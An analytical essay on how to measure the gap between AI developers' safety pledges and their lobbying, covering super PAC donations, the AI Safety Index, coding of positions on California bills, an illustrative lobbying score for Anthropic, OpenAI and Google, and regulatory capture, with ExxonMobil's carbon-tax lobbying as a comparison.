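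Even a winning candidate may not vote the way a donor hopes. Leading the Future supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's largest beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

Counting wins also misses any effect on politicians who were never attacked. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a similar bill. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI money, and the November results support him. But those results may be a poorer guide to low-turnout primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

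### Does Brockman's donation count as OpenAI's?

Greg Brockman signed the September 2026 White House accord on behalf of OpenAI. He had also helped fund Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters reported the two facts together in October, when OpenAI executives were calling for federal safety rules and the group was spending on at least 48 congressional races.

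OpenAI replied in a blog post that the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. In February, Chris Lehane had told staff that employees could support any candidates they liked but that OpenAI would not fund super PACs or social-welfare nonprofits. He told CNN's Hadas Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending.

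Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to counter Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks, while funding a super PAC against candidates who would regulate. Blaettler's group has itself spent more than $1 million on campaigns against two congressional candidates. Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and Leading the Future's spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, said the group wants a strong national framework.

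The donation and OpenAI's policy are fairly close on federal law. Leading the Future wants national rules that override state laws, and OpenAI called for the same in the legislative blueprint it published in June 2026. They are much further apart on state law. OpenAI says it supported the RAISE Act, while Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to keep one of that law's authors out of Congress. The accord doesn't resolve this difference, because its signatories never promised to support legislation or the people who write it.

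The timing also weakens the charge of hypocrisy a little, because the gift may reflect Brockman's views in 2025 better than his views when he signed the accord. He was already a donor by February 2026, before OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits in May and long before he signed. The Brockmans later backed out of a second $25 million donation, after what Bloomberg described as massive pushback from OpenAI employees over the Bores race. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

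OpenAI is right about whose money it was, but the gift still matters because a president who signs public commitments for a company presumably has some influence over how the company interprets them. The donation is reasonable evidence of what one of OpenAI's most senior leaders wanted, but weak evidence of the company's position, especially where OpenAI has taken a different position in writing.

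InfluenceMap's climate measure doesn't use personal donations as evidence, so the same approach would leave Brockman's $25 million gift out of OpenAI's record. The climate measure developed by Leippold and colleagues would include executives' donations.

Counting political spending by a company's leaders and investors as the company's own would produce strange results. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent more than $445 million on the 2026 election, according to NDTV Profit. Including that money would make xAI by far the largest political spender among AI developers, although Musk has many political aims besides AI policy. Including investors' spending would be even stranger. Andreessen Horowitz has a stake in OpenAI, but it also invests in other companies and has its own views on regulation, and OpenAI can't be responsible for every cause its shareholders support.

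Some published totals mix these categories. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations to industry-affiliated election groups at over $180 million and lists OpenAI as a donor, along with Anthropic, Brockman, Altman and the Andreessen Horowitz founders. The figure may be a fair estimate for the industry as a whole, but it can't be used to compare companies. Listing OpenAI also conflicts with the company's statement that it makes no such contributions. A consistent record would also separate the $40 million that Anthropic gave as a company from the $1 million that Amodei gave personally.

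OpenAI says it avoids super PACs because it wants to control its political spending. That reason would also apply to trade associations, but OpenAI belongs to the Data Center Coalition, even though a member doesn't control everything the coalition tells the White House.

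## Building a comparable measure for AI companies

LobbyMap scores whether companies lobby for or against climate policy, but no public index appears to do the same for AI developers and safety rules. Some existing projects collect part of the relevant information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades developers' safety practices and includes lobbying as one of many indicators. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch kept a list of companies' positions on AI laws. Wang and colleagues scored how far companies had kept their White House commitments.

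### Lobbying in the AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gather evidence from public documents and a company survey, and seven outside experts use it to assign letter grades. The institute averages the experts' grades for each area, then averages the area grades to get an overall grade.

Lobbying is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area, along with whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. The experts receive a sheet with a few sentences on each developer's position on each law. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 sheet covered the EU AI Act, SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and federal preemption. The institute added SB 53 in December 2025, then the Illinois audit law (SB 315) and election money in July 2026.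 In the newest sheet, it also notes that CCIA, which represents Google and Meta, opposed SB 315.

The institute doesn't publish a separate grade for lobbying. For information sharing as a whole, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The experts could weigh the ten indicators in this area as they liked. If they weighed them equally, a developer that went from an F (0 points) to an A (4 points) on lobbying would gain 0.4 points in this area and less than 0.07 points overall. That is much smaller than the 0.38-point gap between the overall scores of Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28).

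The institute still found that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and it told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their safety commitments. The experts saw the clearest contrast at Google, where DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, often warns about AI risks while the company is "largely uncooperative on policy". These judgments may be right, but without a score nobody can tell whether the gap between pledges and lobbying is larger at Google than at OpenAI, or whether it has grown at either company since 2025.

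The choice of experts also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, is the president of Encode, which was called Encode Justice when it co-sponsored SB 1047. She may grade fairly, but the evidence sheets include companies' opposition to that bill. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this affected hers.

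### AI Lab Watch and the White House study

AI Lab Watch organized its record by law and linked to original documents. It included companies' formal positions on SB 1047, which are more precise than the institute's summaries. Google registered "Oppose Unless Amended", Meta registered "Concerns", and Anthropic registered "Support If Amended" before the August changes. Stein-Perlman concluded that every US frontier developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that only Anthropic opposed federal preemption.

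The project did not score lobbying numerically, and the record reflects one person's judgment. The record is also out of date. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, before OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audits or called for mandatory federal rules.

Wang and colleagues measured what companies did about their pledges, using only documents the companies had published themselves. Two researchers separately made each of the study's 480 yes-or-no decisions. They agreed on 363 (75.6%) and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

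The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the decisions, so the agreement beyond chance was moderate. Publishing the figure was still good practice, since InfluenceMap has no comparable one. The researchers also released a justification for every score.

Their study can't be used as one half of a gap measure without changes, because they gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it had also done something that contradicted that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

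The study also gives companies no credit for protections they don't disclose. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but some may have good protections that they don't want to describe to thieves. The average score for this commitment is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure must be wrong, because only five of the 16 companies scored above zero and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 21%.

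Newer projects on AI lobbying measure influence or activity. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduces an interactive map of the companies, lobbyists and money involved. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for 200 software and services companies in 2025. Neither scores companies on whether they wanted stronger or weaker rules.

### Did OpenAI oppose SB 53?

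OpenAI's August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom is a good test of how to code a position, because the company asked for a way around California's requirements without naming SB 53.

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute recorded "No public stance" for OpenAI on SB 53 and described the letter under federal preemption. Stein-Perlman counted the same letter as opposition to SB 53, and OpenAI later claimed to have supported the bill.

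The institute's July 2026 report contains two of these readings. The evidence sheet still has "No public stance", but the summary of the experts' comments describes OpenAI as "opposing SB 53". The experts had the sheet when they wrote their comments, so at least one of them probably gave the letter more weight than the staff did.

Google's position on preemption presents a similar problem. In its summer 2025 sheet, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Google DeepMind supported federal preemption, citing Google's response to the US AI Action Plan. In December, the institute cited the same response for a weaker claim, that Google had called for federal leadership on certain issues and warned that state rules could hinder innovation.

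Depending on the rule, an analyst could find no position in OpenAI's letter, by coding only statements that name a bill, or find support, by trusting the company's later account. A better rule is to ask what would have happened if the government had done what the company asked. If Newsom had agreed, developers could have avoided duties in SB 53 by signing the EU code. InfluenceMap gives −1 to support with conditions that would weaken a policy, and OpenAI's request fits that category best. A −2 would be too harsh, because OpenAI didn't ask Newsom to reject the bill.

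The code "No public stance" is also ambiguous. It could mean that a company took an unclear position, which InfluenceMap would score as 0, or that analysts found nothing to score and would leave the cell empty. An AI index would need separate labels for the two, because they can produce very different results.

### AI has no equivalent of the IPCC

InfluenceMap can score a statement about coal because governments have agreed on a temperature goal and the IPCC has reviewed scenarios for meeting it. Governments have not agreed on an acceptable level of risk from AI, and researchers have no comparable set of models showing how much a policy such as annual audits would reduce that risk.

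The nearest candidate for a benchmark is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which independent experts summarize the scientific evidence. *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, notes that the experts' report makes no specific policy recommendations. The IPCC doesn't prescribe policies either, but AI policy lacks an agreed goal, which makes it much harder to use the evidence to assess a bill. An analyst could use the experts' report to judge whether a company describes AI risks accurately, but not whether developers should have 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident.

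Government proposals are another possible benchmark, but federal and state governments in the US disagree about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes federal policy moving toward deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI-related bills. In 2025 Anthropic lobbied against a Trump-backed bill to override state AI rules, according to the Future of Life Institute. That lobbying opposed government policy if the benchmark is the federal proposal, but defended it if the benchmark is state law. InfluenceMap solves a similar problem by excluding governments that have left the Paris Agreement, but AI has no equivalent treaty.

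A company's own pledges would be the most direct benchmark for the gap. The analyst would only have to judge whether the company opposed something it had promised to do, not which policy is best. However, a company that promises little can oppose almost anything without contradicting itself. The companies also don't specify in their pledges whether a state or the federal government should write the rules, so it is unclear whether a company's position on preemption contradicts its pledges.

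Enacted law has the advantage that elected lawmakers have approved it. But a signed law already includes the changes companies obtained by lobbying. Lawmakers removed independent audits from SB 53 before passing it, so a company that had fought the audits could earn full points for welcoming the law.

The choice of benchmark also determines which version of an amended bill an analyst should use:

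| Benchmark | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own pledges | Clauses that match a pledge, as they stood when the company commented | Clauses that match a pledge, as they stood when the company commented | Favors companies that promise little |
| Government proposals | The text before the August 2024 amendments | The text that still required audits | State and federal governments disagree |
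| Expert reports | The text the company commented on | The text the company commented on | The evidence doesn't settle most details |
| Enacted law | None, because Newsom vetoed the bill | The signed text | Favors companies that weakened the bill |

Anthropic's score on SB 1047 depends heavily on which version of the bill it is measured against. Its July 2024 request for amendments would earn −1 against the original text, while its cautiously favorable August letter is closer to +1 against the amended text. InfluenceMap's rule about proposals that industry has already changed would favor using the original text.

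Lawmakers also use comments to fix real mistakes, so that rule would penalize companies for useful advice by treating every amendment as a retreat. The earlier text isn't always stricter, either. For example, the final version of SB 1047 moved its audits to an earlier date.

A tool for comparing bills could make these decisions easier to check. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to score how strongly a policy emphasizes five subjects, including safety and security, national security, and civil and human rights. An analyst could score a bill before and after its amendments to see whether its emphasis on safety had fallen. The tool is designed to measure only emphasis, so it wouldn't show whether the bill would work.

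Carvão and colleagues also argue that no policy analysis can be neutral, since every framework includes choices about what to measure and how to weigh it. Their answer is to make those choices visible. An AI lobbying index could do this by scoring companies against several benchmarks instead of one.

### A small index for three developers

The following example scores Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on SB 1047, SB 53 and federal preemption. It uses LobbyMap's five-step scale, from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support. The scores are illustrative and based on far too little data to rate the companies.

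The starting version follows these rules:

- Code what each company asked for before lawmakers or the governor made a final decision, using the text under discussion at the time.
- Treat support for a state safety bill as positive, and support for preemption as negative if it would remove state laws without replacing them.
- Give all three measures equal weight, and leave a cell empty if the company took no position of its own.

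The linear conversion used earlier for LobbyMap turns the average into a score from 0 to 100:

Score = 100 × (mean + 2) / 4

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| SB 53 (2025) | +2 | −1 | not scored |
| Federal preemption (2025) | +2 | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | 1.67 | −1.67 | −1.50 |
| Score | 92 | 8 | 13 |

OpenAI's mean, for example, is (−2 − 1 − 2) / 3 = −1.67, so its score is 100 × (−1.67 + 2) / 4, or about 8.

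Several of these codes are open to dispute. Anthropic gets +1 on SB 1047 for its August letter, but it didn't ask Newsom to sign the bill, and Stein-Perlman considered the company neutral on the final text. Google gets −1 on preemption because it called for federal leadership, but the institute's summer 2025 wording would justify −2.

With so few items, each coding decision has a large effect. Moving one code by a single step changes Anthropic's or OpenAI's score by 8 points, and Google's by 12.5 because Google has only two scored items.

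### Changing the assumptions

The next table recalculates the scores after changing one assumption at a time.

| Version | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 92 | 8 | 13 |
| OpenAI's position on SB 53 coded 0 | 92 | 17 | 13 |
| OpenAI's position on SB 53 left out | 92 | 0 | 13 |
| Anthropic's position on SB 1047 coded 0 | 83 | 8 | 13 |
| Benchmark: earlier bill texts | 67 | 8 | 13 |
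| Benchmark: enacted law | 100 | 38 | 25 |
| Benchmark: companies' own pledges | 88 | 25 | 25 |
| Benchmark: federal policy on preemption | 58 | 42 | 38 |
| Trade groups carry 30% of the weight | 92 | 8 | 9 |
| Trade groups carry 50% of the weight | 92 | 8 | 6 |

The second and third rows use the same evidence, including the institute's finding that OpenAI had no public stance on SB 53. OpenAI scores 17 and moves ahead of Google if an analyst enters that finding as a neutral position, but scores 0 if the analyst leaves the cell empty.

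Coding the companies against the earlier bill texts lowers Anthropic to −1 on SB 1047, because it had asked for weaker terms, and to +1 on SB 53, on the cautious assumption that its endorsement didn't cover the version with audits. The other two companies' codes don't change.

If enacted law is the benchmark, SB 1047, the bill OpenAI fought hardest, is excluded because it never became law. OpenAI gets +1 for welcoming the next bill, SB 53, after it was signed, and its −2 on preemption stays. Its score rises from 8 to 38 even though its behavior is the same, which is the clearest reason not to use enacted law alone.

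The version based on the companies' own pledges leaves out preemption because they had promised nothing about it. It gives OpenAI and Google −1 on SB 1047 instead of −2, because they had promised safety protocols and testing but not court enforcement, audits or whistleblower protection. Anthropic keeps its +1 on SB 1047 because it accepted a legal duty to publish and follow a protocol. The codes for SB 53 stay the same. OpenAI and Google tie, but Google's score is based on a single item.

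When federal policy is the benchmark for preemption, the codes on that measure change sign. Anthropic's +2 becomes −2, OpenAI's −2 becomes +2, and Google's −1 becomes +1. The codes for the two state bills stay the same, and Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 83 points to 17.

The last two rows add indirect lobbying. TechNet and CCIA, which represent Google, opposed SB 1047, and TechNet opposed SB 53. Stein-Perlman also lists both groups as supporters of preemption. If all of these positions count as −2, Google's trade groups score 0. InfluenceMap's older formula combines this score with the direct score, giving the trade groups a weight of W. When W is 0.3, Google scores 12.5 × 0.7, or about 9, and stays just ahead of OpenAI. It falls behind once W passes one third, and scores about 6 when W is 0.5.

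The example leaves out any trade association memberships that Anthropic and OpenAI have, so their scores don't change in these rows. If OpenAI also paid dues to an association that opposed all three positions, its score would fall too. But even if Anthropic paid dues to such an association and W were 0.5, it would still score 46, well above the other two.

Anthropic comes first in every version. Google ranks above OpenAI in five versions, below it in four, and ties with it in one. An index based on this evidence could reasonably rank Anthropic as more supportive of these safety measures than the other two, but it shouldn't rank OpenAI against Google.

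Even Anthropic's lead depends on the premise that state safety laws are worth having. Someone who thinks these laws do more harm than good could reverse every sign, giving Anthropic 8, OpenAI 92 and Google 88. Climate scores also depend on a premise, but most governments have formally accepted the goal behind them.

The choice of laws also affects the scores. All three measures date from 2024 and 2025, before OpenAI changed its approach. If the Illinois audit law, SB 315, counted as a fourth measure and OpenAI got +2 for endorsing it, the company's score would rise from 8 to 31. A fair index would therefore need a rule for choosing laws that was set before anyone calculated the scores. It could include, for example, every bill on frontier model safety that reached a floor vote and every major federal proposal to override such laws.

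An index would also need a rule on whether executives' political activity counts toward a company's score. In its July 2026 sheet, the Future of Life Institute lists Greg Brockman's role in the super PAC Leading the Future under OpenAI. The example leaves out executives' political donations. Including them would lower OpenAI's score, so an index could publish the company's score with and without them.

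### A gap can close because the pledge gets weaker

A lobbying score measures only one side of the gap. A company can also close the gap by promising less.

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. In February, Anthropic had replaced some of its binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it didn't promise to follow alone. One expert on the institute's panel wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

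Another expert on the panel, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further, writing in a comment on the website of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies were planning to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates what the changes show, because reserving the right to continue is not the same as planning to release an unsafe model. But the companies did give up promises outsiders could have held them to.

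In a hypothetical example, a developer promises never to release a model above a certain level of risk. An analyst decides that this pledge implies a lobbying score of 90 on laws that would enforce such a limit. The developer's actual score is 50, so the gap is 40 points. A year later, the developer replaces its promise with one to consider a pause if its rivals pause too. If the analyst thinks the new pledge implies a score of only 60, the gap falls to 10 points even though the company's lobbying hasn't changed.

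A second developer keeps the original pledge but starts to support stronger laws, and its lobbying score rises from 50 to 80. Its gap also falls from 40 to 10. The two companies would look the same in a table of gaps, although only the second has become more supportive of safety rules. The way to tell them apart is to split the change into two parts:

Change in gap = change in the score the pledge implies − change in the lobbying score

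For the first developer, this is −30 − 0 = −30. For the second, it is 0 − 30 = −30.

The analyst in this example may have been too generous to the first developer. A company that will pause only if its rivals do has made a weaker promise about its own conduct, but it has more reason to support a law that makes everyone pause. A condition about competitors therefore shouldn't automatically lower a pledge's implied score on laws that cover those competitors. In the example, the implied score for such a law might stay at 90, which would keep the gap at 40.

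This argument works less well when the condition is very broad. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development in mid-2026, but the pause would take effect only if well-funded developers in several countries, the US and China among them, all stopped at the same time, on the same conditions and in a way that others could check. No US law could satisfy that condition, so a developer could oppose every American bill that limited development and still claim that its lobbying was consistent with its promise.

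Real companies can also change both their pledges and their lobbying within a few months. Anthropic weakened its own pause commitment in February 2026, then proposed in June that the federal government should be able to block the release of a model that failed its safety tests. A single gap score would combine the weaker pledge with the lobbying for stronger regulation, so a reader couldn't tell how much each had contributed.

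An index could keep a company from making its record look better just by rewriting its pledges. It would compare the company's lobbying with both its current pledge and the strongest one it has made. The first developer in the example would then have a gap of 10 points measured against its current pledge and 40 against its old one. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a pledge, such as new evidence that a threshold was in the wrong place, so the older pledge isn't always the better standard.

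## What opposition to a rule shows about a pledge

A company's lobbying may conflict with its pledge because the pledge was insincere, but there are also more innocent explanations. The explanations in this table can all produce the same measured gap, but they predict different behavior.

| Explanation | Does the company offer a workable alternative? | What happens after lawmakers meet its stated objection? | What does it say in private? |
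|---|---|---|---|
| The pledge is cheap talk | No, or only one with little chance of passing | It finds a new objection | It is more hostile than in public |
| It will act only if rivals must | Yes, a rule that covers competitors | It accepts the rule once competitors are covered | Much the same as in public |
| It prefers another policy | Yes, and it works to get that policy passed | It drops or softens its opposition | Much the same as in public |
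| Its association speaks for reluctant members | The company may, even if the association doesn't | The association may keep fighting without the company | It objects inside the association |

Opposition to a rule is only weak evidence that a company's pledge is insincere, because sincere companies often oppose rules too. Suppose an observer thinks a pledge is equally likely to come from an insincere company or from a sincere one that prefers another policy. If 90% of insincere companies and 60% of sincere ones would oppose a given bill, seeing the company oppose it raises the probability that the pledge is insincere only from 50% to 60%. Now suppose lawmakers remove the clause the company complained about, and it keeps fighting the bill. If 80% of the insincere companies that opposed the bill would do that, but only 20% of the sincere ones, the probability rises to 86%. These numbers are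 invented, but they illustrate why a company's behavior after an amendment can be more informative than its original opposition.

Anthropic's conduct on California's SB 1047 fits a disagreement over policy, since the company proposed specific changes and became more favorable when lawmakers adopted some of them. OpenAI's position is harder to test because it wanted federal rules, and no amendment could have made a state bill federal. OpenAI published a detailed federal proposal in June 2026, almost two years later. That is evidence against the view that it never wanted binding rules, but by then California and New York had passed their own laws, which gave the company a commercial reason to want a single national one.

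AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, takes a harsher view of what companies did in 2024. Its *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that they persuaded the US government to rely on their expertise, and that much of the industry then "pulled out the rug" when California proposed a narrow law. That sequence is consistent with empty promises, but also with a sincere preference for federal rules.

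### ExxonMobil and the carbon tax

Companies choose their public statements carefully, so private ones can be better evidence of motive. In 2021, activists from Unearthed, the investigative arm of Greenpeace UK, posed as headhunters in Zoom interviews with Keith McCoy, a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist in Washington, and Dan Easley, a former lobbyist for the company. Britain's Channel 4 broadcast footage of McCoy on June 30.

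ExxonMobil had publicly supported a carbon tax for years. *Exxon Lobbyist Duped by Greenpeace Says Climate Policy was a Ploy* (Volcovici, 2021) reports that McCoy told the supposed recruiters such a tax was "a nonstarter". He said "the cynical side" of him recognized this, but that supporting the tax "gives us a talking point". The Daily Maverick quotes his explanation: "We can say well what is ExxonMobil for? Well we're for a carbon tax."

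McCoy also described lobbying against other climate measures. He said the company was trying to weaken parts of President Biden's infrastructure bill by lobbying Republicans and moderate Democrats, according to Energy News Bulletin's *Exxon CEO condemns lobbyist claiming carbon tax support was a con*. Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook* presented the interviews as evidence that ExxonMobil was fighting climate policy while claiming to support the Paris Agreement.

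ExxonMobil first responded that its actions were legal and that Greenpeace had "distorted" its position, CBS News reported. After the footage attracted attention, chief executive Darren Woods condemned the lobbyists' statements and apologized for them. He said they "in no way represent the company's position", including its "firm commitment" to carbon pricing, according to Energy Voice. Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021) reported that he also said neither man had helped develop the policy positions they discussed. A post on McCoy's LinkedIn profile said he was "deeply embarrassed" and that his comments did not represent the company's positions.

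Members of Congress drew different conclusions. In a letter to McCoy that July, House Oversight Committee Democrats (2021) wrote that he had described the company's support for a carbon price as a mere publicity stunt. They also quoted him admitting that the company had "aggressively" fought some climate science, and then that it had joined "shadow groups". In the Axios transcript, McCoy denies between those two remarks that the company hid its own science. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace for the full unedited video and transcript so people could see his answers in context.

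The recording shows that McCoy, who was paid to represent ExxonMobil in Washington, saw the company's carbon tax position as useful partly because he expected no such tax to pass, but the executives who adopted the position may have had different reasons. McCoy may have been guessing about their motives, and may have exaggerated to impress a recruiter. The denials are weak evidence too, since Woods and McCoy made them after the broadcast, when both had a strong interest in limiting the damage.

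McCoy's remarks do explain how a company could gain from endorsing a policy it doesn't want. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a carbon tax would cost a company $1 billion and has a 1% chance of passing. If the company's endorsement raises that chance to 1.5%, the expected cost of endorsing is 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million. If the endorsement also brings $20 million in goodwill, the company comes out ahead even if it hopes the tax will fail. If the vote were close and an endorsement raised the chance by 10 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100 million, and the company would stay silent.

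Support for an alternative policy is therefore stronger evidence of a company's sincerity if the policy could pass. Evidence that the company spent money and political favors on a particular bill is stronger still. Axios' *Exxon boss tries to make amends for covert lobbyist tapes* (2021) covered another statement by Woods, issued two days after the broadcast. He said ExxonMobil still backed a carbon tax but was also discussing "sector-based approaches" that would put a uniform, predictable cost on carbon. In 2023 the company opposed federal rules for one sector, power plants. It could argue that those rules imposed standards instead of a uniform cost, so its opposition suggests but does not prove a conflict with Woods's statement.

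Internal documents can be stronger evidence than a secretly recorded conversation, because people write them to guide decisions. Michigan Public (2023) described a Wall Street Journal report on an older Exxon memo, which recommended that any further company research on the greenhouse effect should protect the value of Exxon's oil, gas and coal and preserve its business options. The memo's author told the Journal that Exxon had adopted this as policy. This is good evidence of what the company wanted from its research at the time, but the memo wasn't about the carbon tax. ExxonMobil responded that it had repeatedly acknowledged that climate change is real and had a business dedicated to reducing emissions.

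There is little comparable evidence about AI developers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) wrote in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. For this claim, they cited press reports rather than their own expert interviews.

### When a company gains from regulation

Support for a rule can also be self-interested. Wei and colleagues trace the classic model of regulatory capture to the economist George Stigler's work in 1971. In that model, established companies seek strict rules, such as licensing requirements, that keep new competitors out. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for the broader tactic of accepting a cost that competitors would find harder to bear.

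Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $50 million. If the smaller developer leaves the market and the larger one gains $30 million in profit from its customers, the larger one ends up $20 million ahead, even if the rule makes nobody safer. If the rule exempts small companies, the larger developer pays the $10 million without gaining those customers.

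The economics of AI make it reasonable to suspect that large developers support some rules to keep out competitors. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found that advanced models tend toward natural monopoly, because they cost a great deal to train and little to run. Vipra and Korinek warned regulators about "strategic lobbying" to keep out new firms. But they also argued that weak competition is a reason to impose safety and quality standards, because customers can't easily go elsewhere. So a large developer that supports such standards might be protecting its market position, helping to fix a real problem, or both.

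Regulators also depend on the companies for technical knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. It cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as any process through which special interests affect state intervention. That definition would include even a company persuading lawmakers to correct a drafting error.

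Wei and colleagues define capture more narrowly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. A company that lobbies for selfish reasons hasn't captured anything if the resulting law serves the public. Under this definition, a company's motives, good or selfish, don't determine whether capture occurred.

### David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

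In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging the industry.

Gold reported that when Anthropic announced its political donation in February 2026, it called for "flexible regulation" that would limit risks while letting people benefit from AI and keeping the United States ahead. The transparency rules it wanted would also apply to Anthropic.

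California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, is poor evidence for the simplest version of Sacks's charge. The law's main duties apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals, but not to most startups. Anthropic also opposed the Illinois liability shield, which would have protected both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company interested only in reducing its own legal costs would have supported the shield.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already had a published safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law probably required fewer changes from it than from a developer without one. But a company that had sincerely tried to set a good example would be in the same position.

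Anthropic's 2026 proposal to let the federal government block unsafe models is closer to the licensing in Stigler's model. Whether it would protect established developers depends on details such as what the tests cost, which models they cover, and whether a new company could get a decision as quickly as Anthropic could.

Accusations of capture can be self-interested too. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives that name to the tactic of raising fears of capture to defeat regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of such accusations when they come from companies that would benefit from weaker rules. Sacks may still be right, but his claim needs evidence that the laws Anthropic supported harm the public and that the company's influence helped produce them.

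### What researchers have found about influence on AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They asked the experts what capture of AI policy would look like and showed them a list of ways companies might bring it about. Two researchers then independently coded the transcripts.

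Most of the experts worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. The possibility that companies were using AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The other said companies weren't trying this yet because they hadn't successfully commercialized their products. That reason had weakened by February 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly considering stock market listings.

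Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up as an important channel in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and influence through academia in 10. Some experts counted voluntary pledges as agenda-setting. One said that company safety policies and the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Still, most experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

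The study helps identify channels of influence, but it can't show how often they work. The sample was small, the list may have prompted some answers, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts also disagreed about what AI regulation was for, naming 14 goals, so it is hard to say when an outcome goes against the public interest.

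Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, extended the idea that pledges influence regulation. They analyzed company statements and policy documents using a framework that the legal scholar Tim Wu developed in 2003 to explain how file-sharing software got around copyright law. Wu distinguished between avoiding an existing law and changing it, mainly through lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that technical safety work can serve both purposes. Encryption, for instance, may protect users' privacy while also helping a company argue that data protection law doesn't cover its use of their data.

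Yew and Judge argue that companies present safety tests as rigorous enough to support the conditional promises in their safety frameworks, but describe the science of testing as too new for detailed legislation. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the second claim about SB 1047, calling the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". According to Yew and Judge, the promises make self-regulation look credible, and governments concentrate on developing the science instead of writing binding rules.

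The two claims about testing can both be true, because a test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise it next month but not good enough to write into a statute. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures are ineffective or that companies always intend to avoid regulation. Their examples can't show how much the promises delayed any law. Both Anthropic and OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing in 2026, which doesn't fit a strategy of keeping testing voluntary forever.

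The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a larger study, in which researchers found 249 cases fitting patterns of "corporate capture" in 100 news stories published around four major AI policy events between 2023 and 2025. The patterns included lobbying, officials moving into industry jobs, and claims that regulation stifles innovation.

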